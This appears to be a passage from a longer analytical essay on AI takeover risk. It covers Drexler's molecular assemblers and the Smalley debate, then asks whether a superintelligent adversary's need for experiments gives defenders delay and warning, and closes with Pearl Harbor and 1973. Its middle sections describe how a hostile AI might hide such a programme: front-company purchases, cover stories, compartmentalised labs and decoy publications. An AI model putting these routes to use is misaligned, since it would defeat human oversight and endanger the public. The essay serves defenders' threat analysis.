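Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random, under conditions that favour the reaction they want. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and push it against the exact spot where it should react. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book, describes something more like a desktop factory. Its smallest devices would make molecular parts, and larger ones would join these into products.

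Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the field about a decade ago, lists the performance Drexler expected. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object, or double its own equipment, in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day.

These figures are at least consistent with each other. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, making a kilogram in that time takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ robot arms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a mass for one of Drexler's arms and its supports, and at that mass all of them together would weigh less than a gram. It is much harder to say whether the arms would work.

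### Holding a molecule still

Heat keeps atoms in constant motion, so a tiny arm shakes. The typical error in the position of its tip is

σ = √(kT / kₛ),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond.

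Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres to either side. With this arm, that would happen about once in a million placements. An arm four times as stiff would shake half as much and stray that far only about once in 10²² placements. An arm a hundred times softer would miss most of the time. Drexler's designs rely on diamond and similar materials because small changes in stiffness have such a large effect on the error rate.

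The builder needs this reliability because the machines have so many parts. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), an article in favour of the idea, estimates that a complete assembler would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, all of which must be in the right place. It concludes that errors must be rarer than one in a billion. The table compares the article's rough figures for existing processes with the error rate Drexler calculated for his arm.

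| Process | Error rate | Steps with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| Very good chemical synthesis | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| Ribosome building a protein | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 |
| Cell copying its DNA, after corrections | 1 in a billion | 690 million |
| Drexler's arm (calculated) | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 690 trillion |

DNA copying shows that molecular machinery can be about as accurate as the article requires, although it does a different job and has a second strand of DNA to check against. Nobody has built Drexler's arm, so its error rate has not been measured.

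The 1997 article also explains how a machine might build with diamond. A layer of hydrogen atoms normally stops a diamond surface from reacting. One tool would pull two neighbouring hydrogen atoms off the surface, and another would put a pair of carbon atoms in the gap. Other tools would add more carbon or replace the hydrogen. But to make the first arm, people would need another way to position molecules, such as a much better microscope or a simpler device that assembles itself.

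### The argument with Richard Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In a 2001 article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers."

Smalley had two objections to such fingers. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that they would not all fit. A reaction depends on several atoms at once, so a machine would need several fingers to control them, and the fingers are themselves made of atoms. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

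The two men debated this in letters that Baum (2003) introduced for a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Ribosomes and enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already work without fingers.

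Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so could never make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials used in modern technology. He asked Drexler what chemistry would work without water. Drexler answered that the mechanical arms he proposed would bring molecules together in place of the liquid, and that chemical groups fixed near the reaction could reproduce water's other useful effects. He said that keeping molecules apart until they were in position would prevent most unwanted reactions.

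In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. Drexler had written that a designer could in that case choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley thought the combinations that worked reliably would make up only "a very, very short list."

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes position molecules without them. Smalley was also too sweeping about water. The US National Research Council later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's last objection was a good one, because Drexler's general principles could not show how long the list was. That would take experiments or very accurate calculations.

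The sticking problem later appeared in a simulation by supporters of molecular nanotechnology. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes a tool designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair readily bonded to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, leaving the pair behind took more energy than ripping it off again. In simulations, the germanium version of the tool failed four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. titotal, who does nanoscale simulations for a living, found that surprising but did not feel able to rule it out.

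### Why an expert committee couldn't settle it

Congress asked the National Research Council to assess whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, random motion brings molecules together and those that fit tend to stay together. The committee also chose to consider more ambitious systems like Drexler's. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concludes that self-assembly can make materials and moderately complex devices, but that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that the more ambitious systems would eventually achieve.

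The committee had little evidence because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but building his machines would require tools that did not exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators, cables reaching from the ground into orbit. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has come close to building a space elevator. In 2006 the committee couldn't tell whether Drexler's machines would turn out to be more like rockets or space elevators.

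Other reviewers didn't settle the question either. The Royal Society dismissed molecular nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy found that the Society's report discussed it on only two pages and may have been about a different version from the one in *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones says he thinks supporters seriously underestimate how much surface forces and random motion would disrupt machines this small. He also sees no clear way to get from soft biological machines to hard ones.

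The general idea is also much harder to refute than a particular design. One critic objected that the surfaces of very small diamond balls turn into graphite. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* cites adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond's structure with hydrogen atoms on the outside, which survives melting. So the objection may rule out bare diamond balls but leave a great many other shapes and coatings possible. A supporter needs only one complete design that works, but every step in that design has to work.

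### What experimenters have built

In 1990, IBM researchers used the tip of a scanning microscope to slide 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's initials. They had to keep the surface at four degrees above absolute zero. Ten years later, Hla and colleagues used the same kind of tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

Another technique removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, so that new atoms attach only in the gaps. By 2004, Australian researchers had used it to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in silicon. In 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made from two small clusters of phosphorus atoms in silicon. By contrast, a kilogram of Drexler's product would need more than 10²⁴ atoms in the right places.

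Diamond has been much harder. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build a diamond nanofactory. They hoped to assemble complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all the collaborators worked on theory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had joined after debating the idea as a sceptic, led the only experimental team.

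Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. A microscope needs an atomically sharp tip, and tips get damaged. On silicon, researchers can often repair the tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Calculations about placing carbon on diamond were of little practical use if nobody could see whether the carbon was there. The team moved to silicon and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

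This line of research has since revived a little. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company that works with Freitas, have reported using a specially made molecule to repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope's tip. That resembles the first step in the 1997 article but is still very far from building an arm. In 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

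Experimenters have done more with DNA, because matching strands bind to each other and fold into shapes a designer can choose. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm that an electric field could move between positions in milliseconds. In 2019 another team made DNA tiles that assembled themselves according to simple programs, with fewer than one error per 3,000 tiles. That is excellent for self-assembly, but at one error per 3,000, the chance of getting 10,000 tiles right in a row would be under 4%.

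Protein design has advanced fastest. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments could determine them. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 his group reported enzymes, designed from scratch with the help of AI, that split a common type of chemical bond. They were much less efficient than the best natural enzymes, and designers still have to make and test many candidates to find a good one.

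### Three claims that people often merge

Living cells contain molecular machinery that copies itself, so physics does not rule out self-copying machines in general. In good conditions, some bacteria divide about every 20 minutes, faster than Drexler's factories would double.

A separate claim is that engineers could extend biology's machinery well beyond what evolution has produced. There is good evidence for this in some respects. The National Research Council describes proteins that engineers modified to detect explosives and a molecular motor that they could stop by adding zinc. Other researchers have added new kinds of amino acid to the set that cells use. But it is not clear how far this can go. A commenter replying to titotal pointed out that machines without diamond's stiffness would probably work much as cells do, relying on random motion, often failing and needing other machines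 to repair them.

The third claim is that diamond-like factories could build copies of themselves. Nobody has demonstrated such a factory or anything close to it. The existence of bacteria doesn't show that one is possible, and Moriarty's trouble with diamond is little evidence about what a designer could do with proteins. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) still argued from computer models that factory-style systems made of stiff materials could work. A defender worried about modified organisms does not need to decide whether Drexler is right.

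### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In his scenario for how a superintelligence might kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagined "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and attack at the same moment. The AI would build them in stages, starting with proteins and using each generation of machines to make the next. He presented this as a lower bound, expecting a superintelligence's real plan to be at least as good.

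titotal could not find the phrase in any scientific paper, and traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. After looking into the research on diamond, titotal guessed that at the current pace molecular nanotechnology of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived. AI could speed up calculations, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why an experiment had failed.

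Kokotajlo replied that human progress was irrelevant, because the question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thought it about 80% likely that a self-copying diamond-like factory was possible in principle, while titotal put the chance at 10% or less. They agreed much more about other materials. Both were at least 95% confident that something self-copying could outdo existing life, though titotal had no idea by how much. Kokotajlo guessed a 50% chance of seeing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be diamond-like. Yudkowsky said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people focus on the lack of a known way to build with diamond.

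Readers of the LessWrong copy, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, argued about whether the criticism mattered. Some said the scenario was only an illustration, like the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that a saboteur who can't blow up a ship's boilers may still find another way to sink it. Others replied that the criticism mattered somewhat, since Yudkowsky had repeated the example for years and presumably thought it was one of the clearest. They argued that if ten such examples all turned out to be impossible, people ought to worry less, so they should worry slightly less after the first.

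Both sides have a point, and invented numbers show how much their disagreement might matter. Suppose a defender thinks an adversary has ten possible routes, each with an independent 20% chance of being feasible. The chance that at least one is feasible is 89%. Ruling out one route reduces it only to 87%. But that route's failure might also persuade the defender that people who propose such routes are too optimistic. If the defender then halves the estimates for the other nine, the chance falls to 61%.

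titotal's findings don't justify crossing the route out completely, however. They show that diamond is much harder to work with than supporters expected, and that people were nowhere near building the machines in 2023. They don't show that the machines are impossible.

### Permitted and buildable

Critics of the superintelligence argument should be careful about relying on experts who call a technology impossible. Smalley was an outstanding chemist who knew the subject well, but his most famous objection was to something Drexler had not proposed. Experts' verdicts are much stronger when they can identify a specific law that rules out every version of a plan, as with turning lead into gold by chemistry. Nobody has found such a law against molecular manufacturing in general.

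People on the other side should be just as careful about saying that physics allows something. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled partly because scientists couldn't agree on whether the idea was feasible or how to pursue it. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Either way, a design that breaks no law of physics can remain unbuilt for decades. A superintelligence might shorten that time greatly, but it would still have to solve the practical problems, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

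A defender can learn more by looking at each step of a plan separately. In a version of Yudkowsky's scenario from about ten years before titotal's essay, the superintelligence first works out how to predict protein shapes. By 2020, AI that was far from superintelligent had done that for many proteins. The last step is building with diamond, where researchers are still learning to remove one hydrogen atom at a time.

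## Whether the need for experiments slows an adversary and gives warning

People discovered the trouble with diamond only when they tried to work with it. Critics conclude from cases like this that thinking can't replace experiments, so even a superintelligence would need time to develop new technology. They also conclude that defenders would get some warning, because experiments leave traces. If an adversary could skip the experiments, defenders would lose both the delay and the warning.

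### How much a fast mind can learn from little data

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the average human has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern that turns out to be a message. The senders live outside our universe and think so slowly that people have years to study each small piece of the message. The humans work out the senders' physics from a few pictures and scientific papers, get onto their internet, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials it received in the post. The vials contain the parts of tiny machines. The story takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

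The humans stand for a fast AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect reasoner watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But even his humans rely on experiments. They read about the ones the aliens have already done and learn more from them than the aliens did.

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what would still limit it. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five factors: experiments take real time, some problems need data that don't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. Amodei still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. If he is right, defenders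 would have about a tenth of the time they would have against human rivals.

Amodei and Yudkowsky were partly imagining different machines. Amodei's geniuses are somewhat better than the best human scientists, while the humans in Yudkowsky's story, who stand in for the AI, have about 60 billion years to think for each year that passes for the aliens.

### What thought alone can't decide

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, both explain everything anyone has observed. By Bayes' theorem,

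P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If A and B gave the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A better reasoner might start with better odds, but only a new observation to which A and B give different probabilities can change them.

*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a discussion post, reprints a summary of the story which claims that a huge team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a falling apple. The apple's position in two frames gives its average speed but not its acceleration. Three frames give one estimate of the acceleration but can't show that it is constant, because some curve of constant acceleration fits any three positions. Testing that takes a fourth frame. Someone who prefers simple laws could guess the right one sooner, and other details in the picture,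 such as how far a blade of grass bends, might help, but it would still be a guess.

However, thought can reveal that two theories give different predictions for observations people have already made. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory, general relativity, accounted for the difference, and he needed no new measurements to do so.

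This is much harder when the effect is rare and nobody has recorded it. Suppose a drug is either safe or damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. Even if it is harmful, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of finding no damage, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by only 1.35. Someone who understood the liver perfectly could skip the trial, but they would have needed measurements to gain that understanding.

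### AlphaFold's debt to old experiments

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI replacing an experiment. Measuring a protein's shape can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts many shapes in minutes. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already measured. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story on Scripps News, attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data, which took decades to collect. The program is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

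In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every measured structure in the training data. Anyone can download both the measurements and the predictions, so an AI can use them without repeating the work. The need for data therefore delays an adversary only if nobody has collected the data yet, or if the owners have kept them private.

AI designs for simple viruses also depend on known examples. In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares this to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. King's team also had to build and test about 300 designs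 to find 16 that worked.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how copies of Claude were set to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

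The first follow-up didn't need a new experiment either. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists examined data another team had published in 2022 and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They then confirmed this in their own laboratory by putting the DNA into *E. coli* bacteria. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that the system can edit genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), updated on 28 October, still lists the system's function as unknown.

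Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says the discovery is essentially his. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), he says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre adds that Claude had access to some of his project files and messages, and that the genes are the same ones in the same viruses.

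Mestre accepts that he can't prove Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied more on existing knowledge and human direction than the company described, partly because experts had already prepared the data. Anthropic denies training the model on users' conversations, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, and acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. Nobody has publicly established whether Mestre's unpublished work influenced the result.

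On either account, Claude found the pattern in data that other people had collected. That supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain discoveries people have missed, although Mestre's team had apparently already found this one. Learning what the system does requires laboratory experiments. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

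### Which steps have become faster

In October 2026 Anthropic released figures from several drug projects that used Claude. The figures in the table come from Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* and Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026).

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Summarise a 341-page report on 113 antibody constructs | Under 8 minutes |
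| Review 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Under 3 hours, down from more than 25 |
| Generate about 35,000 antibody designs | About a month |
| Make and test about 1,010 antibody variants | 10 weeks |
| Get a first positive result in mice | Under 18 months |
| Begin human trials | Late 2028 at the earliest |

Claude produced roughly 1,200 designs a day in one project, while a laboratory tested about 14 variants a day in another. The projects are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. The laboratory was already using automated equipment, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*.

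The mouse result also shows why faster analysis isn't enough. Seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random, and they tested the treated mice four to five months after the others. No analysis can reliably separate the drug's effect from whatever else differed between the groups, so someone has to repeat the experiment.

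Better designs reduce the number of tests needed to find one that works. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of designed proteins bound to their targets across 15 targets, with success rates ranging from 90% for some targets to 0% for others. If one design in five works, testing 14 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. If none work, more tests of the same kind won't help, and the designer may not know which is the case before testing.

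Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, shorten the wait between tests. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making about 40 compounds in 17 days, though outside chemists argued that none was new. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 small reactions in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

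These laboratories work best when a robot can repeat the same procedure thousands of times. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Human scientists still do all the laboratory work at Anthropic. Some experiments also have to wait for mice to mature, which even perfect robots couldn't speed up.

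An adversary with an accurate enough model can simulate an experiment instead of waiting for its results. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer models to check its arsenal, but it can compare those models with the results of more than 1,000 earlier tests. A designer working on something new has no such results to check a model against.

Forethought, a research organisation, considered whether a shortage of data might stop AI from improving itself ever faster, and was not convinced that it would. Its argument is mainly about training data, but an AI with all the training it needs could still be unsure whether a particular machine would work.

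### Two atomic bombs and one test

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, produced two designs. The gun design fired one piece of uranium into another. The project's physicists trusted the theory enough that the United States dropped this kind of bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one. They also had too little enriched uranium to spare any for a test.

The gun was too slow for plutonium, so the second design used explosives to crush a plutonium core from all sides at once. Nobody could be sure from calculations that the core would collapse evenly enough. The project therefore exploded a complete device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

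Theory replaced the final test of the gun design, but the design still relied on years of experiments measuring how uranium behaves. Anyone who could read the results would not have had to repeat those experiments, but would still have needed the uranium, which took enormous factories to produce.

Trinity itself would have given an enemy very little warning. People saw the flash from more than a hundred miles away, and the army told them an ammunition store had blown up. The US bombed Hiroshima 21 days after the test. The factories had been visible for much longer. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for its magnets, and the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

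Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov found a different kind of trace when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. He had been looking for responses to his 1940 work, which helped show that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. He concluded that fission research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project. Spies had already told Moscow about British research, so the letter was not the only reason for the project that followed.

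Flyorov could learn from the silence because he knew which physicists should have been publishing. An AI that had never published would leave no such gap, and one that had published could avoid leaving a gap by continuing to release harmless results. Observers can also miss the clue. German physicists held in England in August 1945 were astonished to hear about Hiroshima.

### What an experimental programme gives away

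The bomb project and other secret programmes left several kinds of trace, and an adversary could try to hide each of them.

| Trace | Example | How an adversary might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The Treasury's silver | Small orders through companies with an ordinary use for the goods |
| Energy and buildings | The factories at Oak Ridge | Renting existing laboratories |
| Failures | An anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 that killed more than 60 people | A cover story (Soviet officials blamed infected meat) |
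| Physical residue | Fallout from Trinity that contaminated packaging and spoiled Kodak's film | Contained tests or simulation |
| People | The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs | Giving each worker only a small part of the task |
| Missing publications | The silence that Flyorov noticed | Continuing to publish harmless work |

The more certain an adversary wants to be that a device will work, the more trials it has to run, and each trial risks detection. To be 95% confident that the device fails less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 successful trials in a row. If each trial had an independent 1% chance of revealing the programme, the chance of finishing all 300 unnoticed would be about 5%, compared with about 90% for ten trials. But real trials aren't independent, since an inspector who accepts a cover story once will probably accept it again.

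Cover stories can last a long time. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments knew little about its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

Lawful research can also go unnoticed without much effort to hide it. The public didn't learn about Anthropic's biology laboratory until September 2026, even though few companies attracted more attention that year. The laboratory had been running since the spring, according to a report in The Scientist that Bot Mutiny cites. Suppliers and officials may well have known about it earlier.

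An AI might not need its own laboratory if it could hire outside ones. Mithril Medicine, the company behind the mouse study, was a one-person business that Anthropic bought in July 2026. Its founder used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Infobae reports that the team reviewed six of Claude's errors and found that at least three had reached those laboratories, in emails that people had edited and sent. Two of them went unnoticed for more than four days. These were honest mistakes in a legitimate project, but they show that a person who checks an AI's instructions can still pass on a bad one. If a hostile project were divided among 11 laboratories, each might see only a routine order, like the alien with the vials in Yudkowsky's story.

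Defenders who look for hostile projects also face false alarms. If one biology project in 100,000 is hostile and a check wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, it will flag about 1,000 innocent projects for every hostile one. Defenders may also fail to act on a correct warning, as has often happened in war.

### Attacks that need no new science

New weapons, new materials and engineered organisms would usually need experiments, because they depend on how matter or living things behave in conditions nobody has measured. Self-copying diamond machines would probably need a very large number of experiments. Defenders have their best chance of early warning with plans like these, but the warning would come late if they noticed only the final test.

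Bribery, blackmail, fraud and the seizure of existing weapons need no new science. An AI with money could buy companies or rent computers to run copies of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't have to discover any new facts about nature. Defenders would see no experimental programme before attacks like these, though the preparations can leave other evidence, such as payments or suspicious network traffic.

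Hacking and persuasion do involve trial and error, but the trials are fast and hard to spot. An AI can practise breaking into a copy of the target software, much as the adversary programs practised against a copy of KataGo, and nobody outside the computer running that copy would see the failed attempts. An AI that talks to millions of people can try different arguments on them, and each trial looks like an ordinary conversation. The company running the AI might see a pattern across the conversations if it looked for one.

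The need for experiments also weakens the claim that some plans would be unrecognisable. If a plan relies on facts nobody knows, the AI must first discover them. If it has to do so in a laboratory, defenders may notice the work even though they wouldn't understand the plan. If it can deduce the facts from published data, the discovery might leave no trace except the computing. Defenders who still controlled the computers could record what the AI read and calculated, but they would have to work out what it had found.

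## What surprise attacks in history show about foresight

Governments have often suffered surprise attacks that their own officials had described in writing. A longer list of possible attacks would have done little for victims who imagined the attack but didn't believe it would happen or didn't act on it. History supports the worry about attack routes that defenders haven't listed if victims usually failed to imagine the attack.

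### Four explanations

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote the best-known study of surprise attack, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She separated signals, the clues that point to what the enemy will do, from noise, the clues that mean nothing or point somewhere else. In 1941 American officials could read Japan's diplomatic messages and had plenty of signals, but they also had reasons to expect Japan to attack the Soviet Union, the Philippines or British Malaya. People could easily see which clues had mattered only after the attack.

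In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling says that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A possibility they have never seriously considered looks strange to them. They take the strangeness as a sign that it is unlikely, so they leave it out of their plans without estimating its probability.

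The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He mainly blames leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than analysts who miss the evidence. He thinks the usual remedies, such as always planning for the worst or appointing a devil's advocate, are impractical or create new problems. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals always precede a major failure, yet failures keep happening.

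Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, is more hopeful in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared failures with successes and concluded that defenders' success depends on precise information about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it, not on imagination or clever analysis.

### Pearl Harbor

In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from an aircraft carrier disabled three Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto. Two months later Frank Knox, the US Secretary of the Navy, warned in a letter that Japan might easily begin a war with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). He mentioned successful air attacks on ships in foreign bases, without naming Taranto, and ranked six dangers by probability and importance, with bombers first and torpedo planes second. The army replied that it completely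 agreed about the importance of the matter (War Department, *Air Defense of Pearl Harbor, Hawaii*, 1941).

In March 1941, the air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin of the army and Patrick Bellinger of the navy, signed the *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action*. Much of it matches the attack on Pearl Harbor that December.

| | Martin and Bellinger's estimate | The attack on 7 December 1941 |
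|---|---|---|
| Means | Aircraft from one or more carriers | Aircraft from six carriers |
| Launching point | Probably within 300 miles | About 230 miles away |
| Time of day | Dawn or dusk | Take-off around dawn |
| Declaration of war | Might follow the attack | Followed the attack |
| Submarines | Might attack at the same time | Five midget submarines took part |

American planners had written that a single submarine attack might mean a carrier was nearby. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer and a patrol plane had sunk a small submarine by 6:45. According to the official findings in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, word of the sinking reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12. The bombing began at about 7:55.

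In 1944, the Army Pearl Harbor Board, an official inquiry, questioned the responsible officials. The *Critical Period* chapter of its report contrasts what they had written before the attack with what they said afterwards. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had called a surprise air raid one of the real perils in Hawaii, but told the board that he didn't recall anyone anticipating an attack there. The board concluded that the officials had all expected an air attack and later testified that they had not.

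That conclusion is too strong. Martin and Bellinger had written that if anyone attacked Oahu, the island where the base is, the attack would most likely come from the air. A person can believe this and still think an attack on Oahu unlikely. The navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, which gave commanders in Hawaii some reason to expect an attack elsewhere.

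General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, responded to the warnings by ordering an alert against sabotage only. His aircraft needed four hours' notice to fly, and his men had parked them close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. He told the board that Washington seemed to expect nothing worse than sabotage and that a higher alert would have disrupted training. He had also reported what he was doing and took the lack of objections as approval.

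Martin and Bellinger wanted daily patrols in every direction but said that their crews and aircraft could sustain them for only a very short time, so they needed to know roughly when a raid was coming. Suppose that a day on alert uses one unit of resources and saves 1,000 units if the attack comes that day. The alert is worthwhile only when the daily chance of attack is above 0.1%. A 10% chance of an attack at some unknown time in the next year is about 0.03% a day, which is too low. If a spy narrows the same 10% to one particular week, it becomes about 1.4% a day, which is well above the threshold. This supports Dahl's emphasis on precise warnings, and it means that people who imagine an attack correctly can still have a good reason not to stay on alert for it.

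Planners also misjudged which attacks were feasible. In February 1941 the US Navy's leadership advised that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. It withdrew that advice in June, but the battleships still had no torpedo nets in December. The defenders had considered a torpedo attack but partly discounted it because they did not know that the Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins to keep them from diving into the mud.

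### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had watched their armies gather on its borders. An Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed military intelligence for holding stubbornly to "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

The conception rested on good intelligence about what Egypt's leaders thought. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a more limited war without waiting for the aircraft. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay close to it, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. Israel's defense still relied on Egypt's earlier intentions.

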